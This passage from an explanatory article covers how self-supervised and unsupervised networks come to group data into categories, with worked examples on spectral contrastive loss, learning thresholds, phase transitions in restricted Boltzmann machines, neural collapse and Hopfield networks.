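HaoChen and colleagues also proposed a loss that is easier to analyse than InfoNCE:

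L(f) = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²].

E stands for an average, x and x⁺ are two augmentations of the same photograph, and x⁻ is an augmentation of another photograph drawn at random. The first term rewards similar representations for x and x⁺. The second term penalises representations of x and x⁻ that point in similar or opposite directions, and is smallest when they are perpendicular.

Minimising this loss is equivalent to finding the leading eigenvectors of the graph. Write w_x for the total link weight at x, and make a table with the entry w(x, x′)/√(w_x w_x′) for each pair of images. Now try to reproduce each entry as √(w_x w_x′) f(x)·f(x′). The squared error for one pair is

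w(x, x′)²/(w_x w_x′) − 2 w(x, x′) f(x)·f(x′) + w_x w_x′ (f(x)·f(x′))².

The first part doesn't depend on the encoder. Summing the second part over all pairs gives the first term of the loss, because w(x, x′) is the probability of drawing x and x′ from the same photograph. Summing the third part gives the second term of the loss, because w_x w_x′ is the probability of drawing them independently. A theorem from 1936 shows that the best approximation of such a table with k numbers per image comes from its k leading eigenvectors.

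An eigenvector of the table assigns each image a number, and multiplying the table by this list of numbers scales the whole list by a single factor, the eigenvalue. If all images have equal total weight and the eigenvalue is close to 1, linked images have nearly the same number. Images with positive numbers and images with negative numbers then form two groups with few links between them.

### A worked example with four images

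Take four images: a cat on grass, a cat on a road, a truck on grass and a truck on a road. Suppose that when one augmentation of a photograph gives a particular image, a second augmentation gives the same image with probability 0.5, the other image of the same object with probability 0.4, and each of the remaining two with probability 0.05. If all four images are equally common, these are the entries of the table:

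| | Cat, grass | Cat, road | Truck, grass | Truck, road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, grass | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cat, road | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Truck, grass | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Truck, road | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

To test the division into cats and trucks, give each cat +1 and each truck −1. The first row then gives 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.8, and the other rows give 0.8 or −0.8 in the same pattern, so the eigenvalue is 0.8. With +1 for grass and −1 for road, the first row gives 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.1. The four eigenvectors are:

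| Division | Cat, grass | Cat, road | Truck, grass | Truck, road | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all the same) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Object | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Background | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Mixed | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The lowest possible loss with k numbers per image is minus the sum of the k largest squared eigenvalues. With one number, the best encoder collapses, giving every image the same value, and the loss is −1. A second number lets the encoder separate cats from trucks, which lowers the loss to −1.64. The best representations are then (1, 0.89) for both cats and (1, −0.89) for both trucks, or any rotation of these. A third number lets the encoder also separate the images by background or by the mixed division, but this lowers the loss only to −1.65.

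The object division improves the loss 64 times as much as either of the others, so it comes first. Under some simplifying assumptions, networks also learn these dimensions one at a time during training. If the augmentations had made the link between the two grass images 0.4 and the link between the two cats 0.05, the encoder would have separated grass from road first.

InfoNCE differs from this loss in using the logarithm of a sum of exponentials where the spectral loss uses an average of squares, but HaoChen and colleagues report that the two perform similarly in practice. Esser and colleagues review results for other methods, including Barlow Twins, which makes each dimension agree across augmentations and keeps different dimensions uncorrelated. These methods also learn leading eigenvectors, though not always of the same matrix. Most of the proofs are for linear models or kernel models,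 which very wide networks can resemble.

### What the guarantee says

HaoChen and colleagues prove that a linear probe on the resulting representations makes few errors if two quantities have the right sizes.

The first, α, is the error rate of the best possible classifier that predicts the class of the original photograph from an augmented image alone. It is small if augmentations rarely make a cat look like a truck. The second, ρ, measures how hard it is to cut the graph into k/2 parts, where k is the number of dimensions. Each way of cutting the graph has a part that loses the largest share of its link weight, and ρ is the smallest such share over all the ways of cutting. In the four-image example, each side loses 10% of its weight when cats are separated from trucks. Any cut into three parts must isolate at least two of the images, each of which loses 50%, so ρ is 0.1 for two parts and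 0.5 for three.

The error of the probe is then at most of the order of

α / ρ²,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. If α were 0.001 and ρ were 0.1, this ratio would be 0.1. Augmentations that change the class must therefore be much rarer than connections within a class.

The theorem requires k to be at least twice the number of classes and the network to be able to represent a solution that minimises the loss. The basic version also assumes unlimited unlabelled data, but HaoChen and colleagues extend it to finite samples, where the number of labelled examples only has to grow in proportion to k.

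The guarantee concerns how easily a linear probe can identify a class, which may consist of several clusters. If each dog breed formed its own separate part of the graph, the probe could still group all the breeds as "dog", provided k was large enough to keep the breeds apart.

### Clustering by class during training

In Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, the researchers followed this grouping as it developed. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes that also form 20 superclasses, such as fish or vehicles. Most of their encoders used VICReg, whose loss has two parts:

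- The invariance part is the squared distance between the representations of two augmentations.
- The regularisation part prevents collapse. It penalises dimensions that vary too little across the batch, and pairs of dimensions that vary together.

The encoder first learned to recognise individual photographs. By the end of training, almost every augmented training image was closest to the average representation of its original photograph, while 41% of the training images were closest to the average for their own class, out of 100 classes. Grouping by photograph improved mostly early in training and then levelled off, while grouping by class improved throughout.

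Ben-Shaul and colleagues also found that the invariance part of the loss changed little during training, while the regularisation part kept falling as the accuracy of a linear probe rose. They concluded that regularisation drives the grouping by class. This evidence is only a correlation, and they say it remains unclear how regularisation would produce semantic classes. Varying the strength of regularisation would be a better test than removing it, because without it the encoder could collapse.

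The four-image example suggests a possible mechanism. Giving all images the same representation already makes augmentations of the same photograph agree, so agreement alone does not favor separating cats from trucks. The part of the loss that prevents collapse pushes the network to use another dimension. Dividing the images by object uses that dimension with the least loss of agreement, because it puts the fewest pairs of augmentations on opposite sides.

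Grouping also improved with depth. Linear probes were generally more accurate on deeper layers, although accuracy on the 100 classes peaked before the last layers. Accuracy on the 20 superclasses gained relatively more from depth, which suggests that the deepest layers are better suited to broader categories.

To test whether the encoder would group images by any set of labels, the researchers took labels from a separate classifier at different stages of its training. The classifier's early labels were nearly arbitrary, and its late ones were close to the true classes. As the encoder trained, its representations became much better at predicting the late labels but hardly better at predicting the early ones.

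The comparison with supervised learning is less clear. The self-supervised encoder was slightly better than a supervised network at assigning test images to the nearest class average, but the supervised network improved considerably when it was also trained with augmentations.

### How close the contrastive loss is to a supervised one

Luthra, Yang and Galanti explain the grouping without a graph, by comparing the ordinary contrastive loss with a supervised version, NSCL, that uses labels to leave out comparisons between images of the same class. NSCL pushes an image of a cat away from images of trucks and dogs, but it doesn't push images of different cats apart or pull them together.

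With many classes, few of the images in the comparison belong to the same class, so leaving them out hardly changes the loss. For C classes of equal size, Luthra and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ contrastive loss − NSCL loss ≤ log(1 + e²/(C − 1)).

The e² appears because similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible exponential in the loss is e² times the smallest. The bound is 0.60 for 10 classes, 0.07 for 100 and 0.007 for 1,000. By contrast, a collapsed encoder would have a loss of about 6.9 when each image is compared with 1,023 others. The proof holds for any encoder, data and augmentations, but it uses a version of InfoNCE that leaves the matching pair out of the denominator. Classes of unequal size need a more general formula, which depends on the largest class.

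The formula assumes a temperature of 1. At a temperature of τ, e² becomes e^(2/τ). For 100 classes, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the bound from 0.07 to 0.44. At a temperature of 0.1, the bound is about 13 even for 1,000 classes, which makes it useless.

Luthra and colleagues tested the result by training encoders on random selections of classes, five for each number of classes. The gap between the losses shrank as the number of classes grew and stayed below the bound, although it widened slightly during training. They also trained one network with each loss, and both reached similar values of the NSCL loss.

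The bound holds for any labelling with classes of the same size, including one that assigns photographs to classes at random. It therefore can't explain by itself why the encoder groups cats with other cats rather than with an arbitrary set of photographs. Something in the data, the augmentations or the network must favour one labelling over another.

The two losses also have different ideal solutions. With balanced classes, enough dimensions and no restriction on the encoder, NSCL is lowest when all images of a class have the same representation and the classes are as far apart as possible. For three classes, this means three directions 120 degrees apart. The label-free loss can't produce such an arrangement for every labelling at once, because merging all the images of a class would discard everything except that label, including the differences that other labellings depend on.

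Label-free encoders partly group the examples of a class. Training only modestly reduced each class's overall spread relative to the distance between classes, but it reduced the spread along the line joining two class centres by about a factor of ten. Images of cats, for example, remain scattered, but mostly in directions that don't bring them closer to images of trucks, so a linear probe can separate the two classes even if neither forms a tight cluster.

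Luthra and colleagues use this to bound the error of a classifier trained with a few labelled images. They call the bound fairly tight, but with 500 labelled images per class it only shows that the error is below 0.45 on two-class tasks, where guessing would give 0.5.

Two losses can have similar values and still produce different encoders, so Luthra, Mishra and Galanti (2025), in *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared the representations directly. They trained pairs of networks from the same starting point with the same batches and augmentations, and measured their agreement with centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares the pattern of similarities between images in the two networks, and equals 1 when the patterns are identical.

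After 1,000 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, the contrastive and NSCL networks had a CKA of 0.87. The agreement was stronger with more classes and higher temperatures, as the theory of Luthra and colleagues predicts, but it declined when training continued for much longer. The networks' weights drifted apart even while their representations stayed similar. The theory guarantees much less similarity than the experiments found, and Luthra and colleagues say the guarantee can become meaningless after the first few passes of large-scale training.

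The result depends heavily on which supervised loss one chooses. The usual supervised contrastive loss also pulls images of the same class together, and its CKA with the label-free network was only 0.043. So "approximately supervised" means close to a loss that uses labels in a very limited way. The accuracy of linear probes on the test images shows what the labels add:

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet | Tiny-ImageNet |
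|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, no labels | 90.2% | 65.7% | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| NSCL | 94.1% | 68.4% | 72.6% | 45.8% |
| Supervised contrastive | 94.7% | 69.5% | 76.0% | 48.7% |
| Ordinary classification | 93.4% | 68.0% | 74.0% | 52.6% |

The label-free encoder comes within 3 or 4 points of ordinary classification on the two CIFAR datasets but falls 8 or 9 points short on the other two.

### Whether augmentations connect a class

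The main objection to the graph explanation is that its guarantee assumes what needs explaining, namely that images of the same category are connected in the graph. Cropping and recolouring a photograph of a sleeping black cat will never produce a photograph of a white cat in mid-jump. If no chain of intermediate photographs connects the two, nothing in the graph leads the encoder to group them.

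HaoChen and colleagues reply that the chain only has to exist among all possible photographs, which include many intermediate cats. They cite experiments by Wei and colleagues (2020) that found this kind of connection. They also prove that the assumption holds for some artificial data, such as points scattered around several separate centres, when the augmentation adds a small amount of random noise. For photographs, the assumption is hard to check directly because nobody can build the full graph, which contains every possible augmented image.

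Stronger augmentations help only up to a point. In the artificial case, ρ grows in proportion to the noise while the noise is small, so more noise connects each class better. Once the noise is comparable to the distance between classes, it starts to link different classes too, and α rises. The right strength also depends on the task. Cropping usually leaves a cat recognisable, but Esser and colleagues point out that it can cut the tumour out of a medical scan and so change the correct diagnosis.

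Ben-Shaul and colleagues' test with arbitrary labels shows that encoders favour real classes, as the graph explanation predicts. But it doesn't show that the augmentations are responsible, because the network itself may contribute. An encoder can't compute every possible function, and it may have to give similar-looking images similar representations even when no augmentation links them.

HaoChen and Ma (2023) analysed the spectral loss by relying on the limits of the encoder, rather than assuming that augmentations connect the images within a class. Parulekar and colleagues (2023) obtained a related result for InfoNCE. They assumed an encoder so limited that it could not split a natural cluster without also separating some images from their own augmentations. Splitting the cluster would then raise the loss, so the best encoder of this kind keeps it whole, even if no chain of augmentations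 connects its two sides.

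## How categories appear and split in phase transitions

An encoder can't learn a grouping from too few examples, however well the augmentations connect each class, and it doesn't learn all its groupings at once. In simple models, the network learns nothing about a category until the number of examples passes a threshold, and during training broad groups appear first and then split into narrower ones. These are phase transitions, like the one in the percolation model, but they happen when the amount of data or the size of the network's weights passes a critical value.

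### How many unlabelled examples a category needs

Suppose each input is a list of N numbers, and the inputs form two equally common clusters, one centred at v and the other at −v. Noise with variance 1 in every direction scatters the inputs around their cluster's centre. A learner estimates the direction of v, the only direction in which the clusters differ, from n unlabelled inputs. The overlap is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between this estimate and v. It is 0 when the estimate is useless and 1 when it is perfect.

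Buhot and Gordon, in *Phase transitions in optimal unsupervised learning*, calculated the best overlap that any method can reach when N and n are both very large. (They did this in the 1990s, after Watkin and Nadal had studied clusters with the same noise in every direction.) For the two clusters above, the best overlap is zero until

n/N = 1/|v|⁴,

where |v| is the distance from the midpoint to either centre. Beyond this threshold, the overlap rises continuously from zero. Physicists call the delay retarded learning.

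With N = 1,000 and |v| = 0.5, the threshold is 16 examples per dimension, or 16,000 in total. With 15,000 examples, no method does better than picking a direction at random. Moving the centres twice as far apart, to |v| = 1, lowers the threshold to 1,000 examples.

The delay occurs because the two clusters cancel out in the average, which is zero whatever the direction of v. The learner therefore has to rely on the spread of the data. The variance along v is 1 + |v|² = 1.25, compared with 1 in every other direction. But in 1,000 dimensions, a random sample always looks stretched in some direction by chance. In a large sample of pure noise, the greatest variance in any direction is about (1 + √(N/n))², which is 1.56 for 16,000 examples. Chance also inflates the variance measured near v, to

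(1 + |v|²)(1 + N/(n|v|²)).

With 16,000 examples, the greatest variance in any direction is 1.56, the same as for pure noise, so the clusters are only just hidden. With 32,000 it is 1.41, compared with 1.38 for pure noise, and the direction of greatest variance now points partly along v.

Labels remove the problem. The learner can multiply every input from the second cluster by −1, so that all the inputs are centred at v, and then take their average. This improves the guess from the first examples:

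| Examples | Overlap without labels | Overlap with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 16,000 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 32,000 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 64,000 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The column without labels gives the result of principal component analysis in the limit of large N. This result is close to the best possible for these clusters. In 1,000 dimensions, the zeros would be about 0.03, the typical overlap of a random direction.

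Even a perfect guess does not separate these clusters well. The centres are only one standard deviation apart, so 31% of the inputs lie on the wrong side of the midpoint.

The learner also needs less data if it knows which inputs belong together. Suppose it receives pairs from the same cluster, with independent noise. Averaging each pair halves the noise variance, which has the same effect as multiplying |v| by √2 and lowers the threshold from 16,000 single inputs to 4,000 pairs. Augmentations supply similar pairs, but two crops of one photograph share most of their "noise", so the gain should be smaller.

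Clusters can also be narrower along the line between their centres than in other directions. If the centres are at 0.8 and −0.8 and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.6 along this line, the total variance along it is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the same as in every other direction. Principal component analysis therefore cannot find the line, however much data it has. The inputs still form two clusters along the line, which a method sensitive to the shape of the distribution could detect. Buhot and Gordon found that learning can then begin only when the overlap jumps from zero to a clearly positive value.

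Buhot and Gordon used the replica method, which is standard in the physics of disordered materials but is not a mathematical proof. Herschkowitz and Opper later proved bounds on what any learner can infer from such data. According to the comment *Rigorous Bounds to Retarded Learning*, they concluded that retarded learning occurs whenever the data average to zero along the hidden direction. The comment adds that learning can become possible through a jump, earlier than one would expect from the variance alone.

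Photographs don't have equal noise in all directions, so nobody can use the formula to calculate how many cat pictures an encoder needs.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

Physicists have also studied these thresholds in restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), an early kind of neural network for unlabelled data. RBMs became popular for preparing the layers of deep networks before the main training (Decelle and Furtlehner, 2020, *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory*). They are useful for theory because they have the same mathematical form as some models of magnets.

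An RBM has visible units v_i, one for each number in the input, and hidden units h_a, whose values serve as the representation. A weight w_ia connects each visible unit to each hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer. If every unit is either +1 or −1, the RBM gives each combination of values the probability

p(v, h) = exp(Σ v_i w_ia h_a) / Z,

where the sum runs over all pairs of a visible and a hidden unit, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Most versions also have a bias for each unit, which makes one of its values more likely.)

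For example, in a network with two visible units and one hidden unit, with both weights equal to 1, the inputs (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) each have a probability of 0.395, and the two mixed inputs each have a probability of 0.105. With weights of zero, all four would have a probability of 0.25. The hidden unit makes the two visible units tend to agree, although they aren't directly connected.

Training changes the weights to make the training data more probable. The gradient of the average log-probability L is

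∂L/∂w_ia = ⟨v_i h_a⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_a⟩_model.

The first average is taken with the visible units set to real inputs, and the second with inputs the RBM generates. If a visible unit and a hidden unit agree more often on real inputs than on generated ones, training increases the weight between them. The weights stop changing when the two averages match.

The second average is hard to compute exactly because the work doubles with every unit added to the smaller layer, so researchers estimate it by sampling. They draw random values for the hidden units given the visible ones, then for the visible units given the hidden ones, and repeat.

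In *Statistical mechanics of unsupervised feature learning in a restricted Boltzmann machine*, Huang (2016) asked how many inputs a learner needs to recover the weights of an RBM with one hidden unit. Each weight was +β/√N or −β/√N, where N is the number of visible units, and the learner had to find the signs. The threshold was 1/β⁴ inputs per visible unit. This is the same formula as for two clusters, because the hidden unit's two values produce two clusters whose centres are about β from the midpoint. Like Buhot and Gordon's formula, it comes from a replica calculation. Huang also found a discontinuous transition in this model.

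*'Place-cell' emergence and learning of invariant data with restricted Boltzmann machines* (Harsh, Tubiana and colleagues, 2020) reports a threshold in the number of training examples for RBMs trained by gradient steps. Each input was a ring of black and white dots in which neighbours tended to have the same colour. With too few rings, the weights fitted the noise in the sample and had no clear spatial pattern. After training on 10,000 rings of 100 dots, an RBM with one hidden unit had large weights on one stretch of the ring and small weights elsewhere. The stretch was longer when the colours stayed correlated over a longer distance. Its location depended on the random starting weights, because no position on the ring is special.

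Harsh and colleagues estimated the threshold by comparing the greatest variance in perfectly sampled rings with the greatest variance that chance produces in pure noise. The estimate is about 2.4 rings per dot if neighbouring dots agree 73% of the time, and about 90 if they agree 55% of the time. The method is rough because it ignores how chance inflates the variance along the true direction. For the two clusters in 1,000 dimensions, it would give about 72,000 examples instead of 16,000.

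In another dataset, each of the 100 positions on the ring had one of ten angles instead of a colour, and neighbours tended to have similar angles. The hidden unit's weights depended on the angle once there were about 3,000 training rings, but they became concentrated at one location only with about 50,000. In some variants of the data, the weights became concentrated at one location before they depended on the angle. Two properties of the same data can therefore have different thresholds, and a network trained on an amount of data between those thresholds will represent only one of the properties.

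### How training splits one group into two

Even with unlimited data, a network starts with random weights and has to develop its categories during training. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues, 2024) derives how this happens in an RBM with one hidden unit. The data contain one pattern ξ, a list of +1s and −1s, and each input is a noisy copy of ξ or its opposite, −ξ. Each input unit matches the copied pattern with probability (1 + m)/2, where m is the average agreement between the input and that pattern. In one setting m is about 0.81, so about 91% of the units match. The paper simplifies the mathematics by letting the hidden unit take any value instead of only +1 or −1.

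At first the weights are tiny, and the RBM generates almost completely random inputs. The model term of the gradient is then close to zero, so only the data term changes the weights. If U is the component of the weights along ξ and t is the training time, then

dU/dt = m²U, so U(t) = U(0) e^(m²t).

The weights grow exponentially along ξ, while their components in other directions stay constant. With m = 0.81, U grows by a factor of 100 in about seven units of time.

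For a while this hardly changes what the RBM generates. Suppose a small push makes the visible units lean slightly towards ξ. They push the hidden unit, which pushes them further in the same direction. Each round trip multiplies the lean by the mean squared weight s, so the total response is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s).

The response is 10 when s is 0.9 and 100 when s is 0.99, and it diverges when s reaches 1. (The percolation threshold arises in a similar way.)

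Once s is above 1, a lean in either direction sustains itself, and the RBM generates inputs that resemble either ξ or −ξ. The two groups start at the same point and move apart continuously, just as a magnet gradually gains strength as it cools below its critical temperature. Physicists call this a second-order transition. In the example with m = 0.81, the mean squared weight settles at 1.4, where the model's averages match those of the data.

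The derivation is exact only for an infinite number of visible units, but simulations with a moderate number of units agreed closely with it. Bachtis and colleagues found similar behaviour for an RBM with binary hidden units.

### From coarse groups to fine ones

To study how groups split further, Bachtis and colleagues used two related patterns, ξ¹ and ξ². These patterns and their opposites produce four clusters. The two patterns agree on a fraction (1 + κ)/2 of the units and are opposite on the rest. If κ is 0.5, for example, they agree on 75% of the units.

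As an illustration, let ξ¹ be cats and ξ² dogs, and let −ξ¹ and −ξ² be cars and trucks. The units on which cats and dogs agree distinguish animals from vehicles. The other 25% distinguish cats from dogs, and cars from trucks. While the weights are small, their components along these two divisions grow at the rates

coarse division: r²(1 + κ)/2
fine division: p²(1 − κ)/2.

The values r and p measure how reliably the units in each part match their pattern, and r is larger than p. If κ is 0.5, the growth rates are 0.75r² and 0.25p², so the coarse split grows more than three times as fast as the fine one. At one possible noise level, r is almost 1 and p is 0.86, which gives rates of 0.75 and 0.18. With 1,000 visible units, the coarse split occurs after about 5 units of time and the fine split after about 19, ignoring constants that depend on the starting weights.

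Between the two transitions, the RBM generates animals and vehicles, but the units that would distinguish a cat from a dog are still random. At the second transition, each group divides in two. More patterns lead to more transitions, and Bachtis and colleagues call this sequence a cascade.

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) separates categories in an order that depends on how much of the variation in the data each division accounts for, not on its importance to people. The weights first grow along the principal components of the data. If the background affected more pixels than the animal did, the RBM would separate grass from road before it separated cats from dogs.

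### Tests on genomes, digits and faces

Bachtis and colleagues then trained RBMs with many binary hidden units on three real datasets. One is a human genome dataset that records each person's genetic differences from a reference as 805 zeros and ones. The others are MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces).

With many hidden units, the weights form a matrix, which can be written as a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called its singular value. For units that take the values 0 and 1, the theory predicts the first transition at a singular value of 4.

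When the RBM was trained on genome data, its singular values rose abruptly one after another. The inputs it generated first formed a single cloud, which split in two as the first singular value passed 4 and split again as the second one grew. The real data contain several distant clusters, which correspond to the continents the people came from. The RBM's directions matched the principal components of the data for a time, but changed later in training. The current theory doesn't explain this later change.

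In a finite system, the response can't become infinite, so an abrupt but smooth change can look like a phase transition. To tell the two apart, Bachtis and colleagues used a standard test called finite-size scaling, repeating the training with inputs of different sizes. The theory predicts that when the system is four times as large, the maximum response is twice as high and the transition half as wide. The curves should coincide once they are rescaled accordingly.

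| Dataset | Sizes of the inputs | Critical value predicted | Critical value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 14×14 to 56×56 pixels | 4 | 4.45 |
| CelebA faces | 45×45 to 128×128 pixels | 4 | 4 |
| Human genomes | 201, 402 and 805 positions | 4 | 5.25 |

The rescaled curves coincided near the transition, most clearly for the larger sizes. On MNIST, the response also followed the predicted formula over several powers of ten, with only the critical value adjusted to fit. For the genomes, the critical value was about 30% above the prediction, more than the slight increase Bachtis and colleagues had expected from biases.

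Enlarging an MNIST digit from 28×28 to 56×56 adds pixels but no detail, so it is not quite the same as collecting a larger image. The number of hidden units also changed with the size of the inputs. The test is therefore good evidence that the transition in these RBMs becomes sharper with size, but weaker evidence about what would happen with larger natural images.

The scaling test covers only the first transition. On MNIST, though, the responses for the first ten directions rose similarly as each singular value approached 4, which suggests that the later transitions are of the same kind.

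Bachtis and colleagues also tested directly whether the RBM had formed separate groups. They added a term that favoured one of the two groups, gradually reversed it, and then reversed it back. After the first transition, the generated inputs jumped from one group to the other, and the jumps in the two directions occurred at different strengths of the term. This effect, called hysteresis, is also seen in magnets. It occurs because the system has to cross a region of low probability between the groups.

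Near each transition, sampling takes much longer to produce inputs that represent the model properly, so the gradient estimate becomes less reliable. The cascade still appeared when the researchers used sampling that needed less computation and was less accurate.

### Learning one direction at a time

Linear networks also learn strong directions before weak ones. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct product is s. Gradient descent on the squared error changes a at the rate

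da/dt = b(s − ab),

and changes b in the same way. If a and b are equal and small, their product grows roughly as e^(2st) until it approaches s. For two separate directions with s = 3 and s = 1, both starting from a product of 0.001, the products reach half their final values after 1.3 and 3.5 units of time. The error therefore falls in two distinct steps. Starting from 0.1, the times are 0.6 and 1.1, and the steps are much less distinct.

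Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the training of deep linear networks exactly in 2013. According to Bachtis and colleagues, the early work on these networks showed that the weights grow exponentially and that the network learns a hierarchy through rapid drops in error. A linear network learns the directions along which groups differ, but it can't divide its inputs into separate groups as an RBM does. If the inputs form one continuous cloud, so do their representations.

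Simon (2023), in *On the stepwise nature of self-supervised learning*, describes a similar result for joint embedding methods. He and his co-workers solved the training of a linear encoder f(x) = Wx with the Barlow Twins loss, starting from small weights. The encoder learns the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

Γ = E[x x′ᵀ],

where x and x′ are two augmentations of the same image. It learns them one at a time, in the order of their eigenvalues. The result extends to very wide networks, whose training is also approximately linear.

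In the earlier example with four images, an encoder of this kind would separate cats from trucks well before it separated grass from road.

Simon and his co-workers also trained ResNet-50 encoders on STL-10, a collection of photographs, with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. With all three methods, the loss fell in steps, and at each step the representations spread into one more dimension, from nearly a single point to a line, then to a surface. The researchers used smaller starting weights and a smaller learning rate than usual to make the steps easier to see, so the steps may be less distinct in ordinary training.

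Simon notes that the first few dimensions an encoder learns sometimes represent an image's average hue and saturation rather than categories. He also suggests that self-supervised training is slow because the later dimensions have small eigenvalues and take a long time to grow. This remains a hypothesis, but it would explain why a distinction between similar categories can take much longer to learn than a broad one.

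### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. A trained model already contains its categories, but each new image acquires its class at some point during this process.

A simple calculation shows why broad classes should come first. Suppose the centres of two groups lie at a distance |v| from their midpoint, and ignore the variation within each group. If noise with standard deviation σ covers an image, the best possible classifier identifies its group with a probability that depends only on |v|/σ. Let |v| be 10 for animals and vehicles, and 1 for cats and dogs:

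| Noise σ | Animal or vehicle | Cat or dog |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 50% |
| 10 | 84% | 54% |
| 1 | Almost 100% | 84% |

When σ is 10, the image is usually recognisable as an animal or a vehicle, but telling a cat from a dog is still little better than guessing. The model has to determine the broad class before the narrow one.

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) reported that the class of a diffusion model's image changes abruptly at a particular noise level, and interpreted this as a phase transition that reflects the hierarchy in the data. Bachtis and colleagues cite other research that also explains image generation in diffusion models as a sequence of transitions. Groups split similarly in diffusion models and RBMs, but an RBM's groups split as its weights change, whereas a diffusion model's weights are fixed while it generates an image.

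### Semantic structure that appears early and fades

Broad groups sometimes disappear as training continues. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from a puzzle about language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text. A long passage almost never occurs twice, so it usually has only one continuation in the training data, which is in effect its label.

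If each input has one label and all labels are equally common, theory predicts that long training of this kind should lead a classifier to the same arrangement as the ideal solution for NSCL, with one point for each label and all points equally far apart. Researchers call this neural collapse, which differs from the collapse in which all inputs get the same representation. Under neural collapse, a car would be as far from a truck as from a dog, yet language models clearly represent cars as more similar to trucks than to dogs.

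Zhao and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each of the 800 inputs consists of an identification number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The network has to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels don't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

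The researchers compared the similarities between all pairs of representations with two predictions. In the semantic prediction, similarity depends on the number of shared attributes: two if both colour and shape match, one if only one matches, and zero if neither does. In the collapse prediction, it depends only on whether the labels are the same. With eight labels, the cosine between any two representations with different labels would be −1/7.

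After about 30 passes through the data, the representations fitted the semantic prediction closely, with a correlation near 1 for some networks. By 10,000 passes, the semantic structure had weakened and the representations had moved towards the collapse prediction. The largest networks had the strongest semantic structure early and came closest to collapse later. A shortage of capacity therefore can't explain why the semantic structure appeared.

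The second language has simple sentences in which the categories of the subject and verb determine the category of the object. In the third, the object's category depends on the nested structure of the sentence. In both, semantic structure appeared early and later weakened, though less completely than in the first language. In the third language, networks with only 8 or 16 dimensions retained more of this structure. Across the experiments, semantic structure could remain visible in earlier layers when the last layer had moved towards collapse.

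These measurements come from small networks. Zhao and colleagues also proved two theorems about a simpler model, which adds up the vectors of the words in an input and scales the result to length 1. Under certain assumptions about the starting weights, the first training step moves the similarities towards the semantic pattern. If training reaches a global minimum of the loss, the similarities match the collapse pattern. The theorems do not cover transformers or show how long the semantic structure lasts between these two points.

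The scaling of the vectors matters in this model. Without it, training converges to the semantic pattern instead of moving on to collapse.

In an RBM, a fine split leaves the coarse groups in place, so cats and dogs remain closer to each other than to vehicles. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the semantic relationships between labels were strongest well before the end of training, and continued training weakened them while making the labels more distinct.

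It is unclear whether large language models reach the later stage. The artificial experiments repeated the same data thousands of times, while language models usually see most of their text about once. Their training may end while the semantic structure is still strong, or new text may change the process altogether. Short passages complicate this further, because the same few words often occur with several different continuations, and a model can also learn which contexts are alike from the continuations they share.

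## Associative memory networks that turn examples into prototypes

A Hopfield network represents a category as a stable state of the whole network, rather than with hidden units as a restricted Boltzmann machine does. It classifies an input by moving from that input to a stable state. A network that has stored only noisy examples can acquire a stable state at their prototype, the typical pattern behind them, even though the prototype was never among its inputs. The model is simple enough to calculate when this happens.

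### The Hopfield network

John Hopfield described the network in 1982 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (Dehghani, 2026) points out that Amari, Kohonen and others had built networks that recall patterns by association before him. Hopfield's contribution was to show that recall steadily lowers the network's energy, much as a ball rolls downhill.

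The network has N units, each with a value s_i of +1 or −1. A weight J_ij connects each pair of units and is the same in both directions. One unit at a time adds up its input,

h_i = Σⱼ J_ij s_j,

and takes the sign of the result as its new value. The energy of the whole network is

E = −½ Σ J_ij s_i s_j,

where the sum runs over all i and j that differ. When unit i flips, the energy changes by 2 s_i h_i, with s_i as it was before the flip. A unit flips only if s_i and h_i have opposite signs, so every flip lowers the energy. The number of possible states is finite, so the flips must eventually stop. If all units changed at the same moment, this argument would fail, and the network could alternate between two states for ever.

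To store patterns, the network uses the Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. For K patterns ξ¹ to ξ^K, each a list of N values of +1 or −1, the weights are

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ.

Two units that agree in most of the patterns have a positive weight between them, and two that usually disagree have a negative one. For example, storing the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) gives a weight of ¼ between units 1 and 2 and between units 3 and 4, and −¼ between all other pairs. If the network starts at (+1, +1, −1, +1), the last unit's input is −¼ − ¼ − ¼ = −¾. The unit flips to −1, which restores the pattern and lowers the energy from 0 to −1.5.

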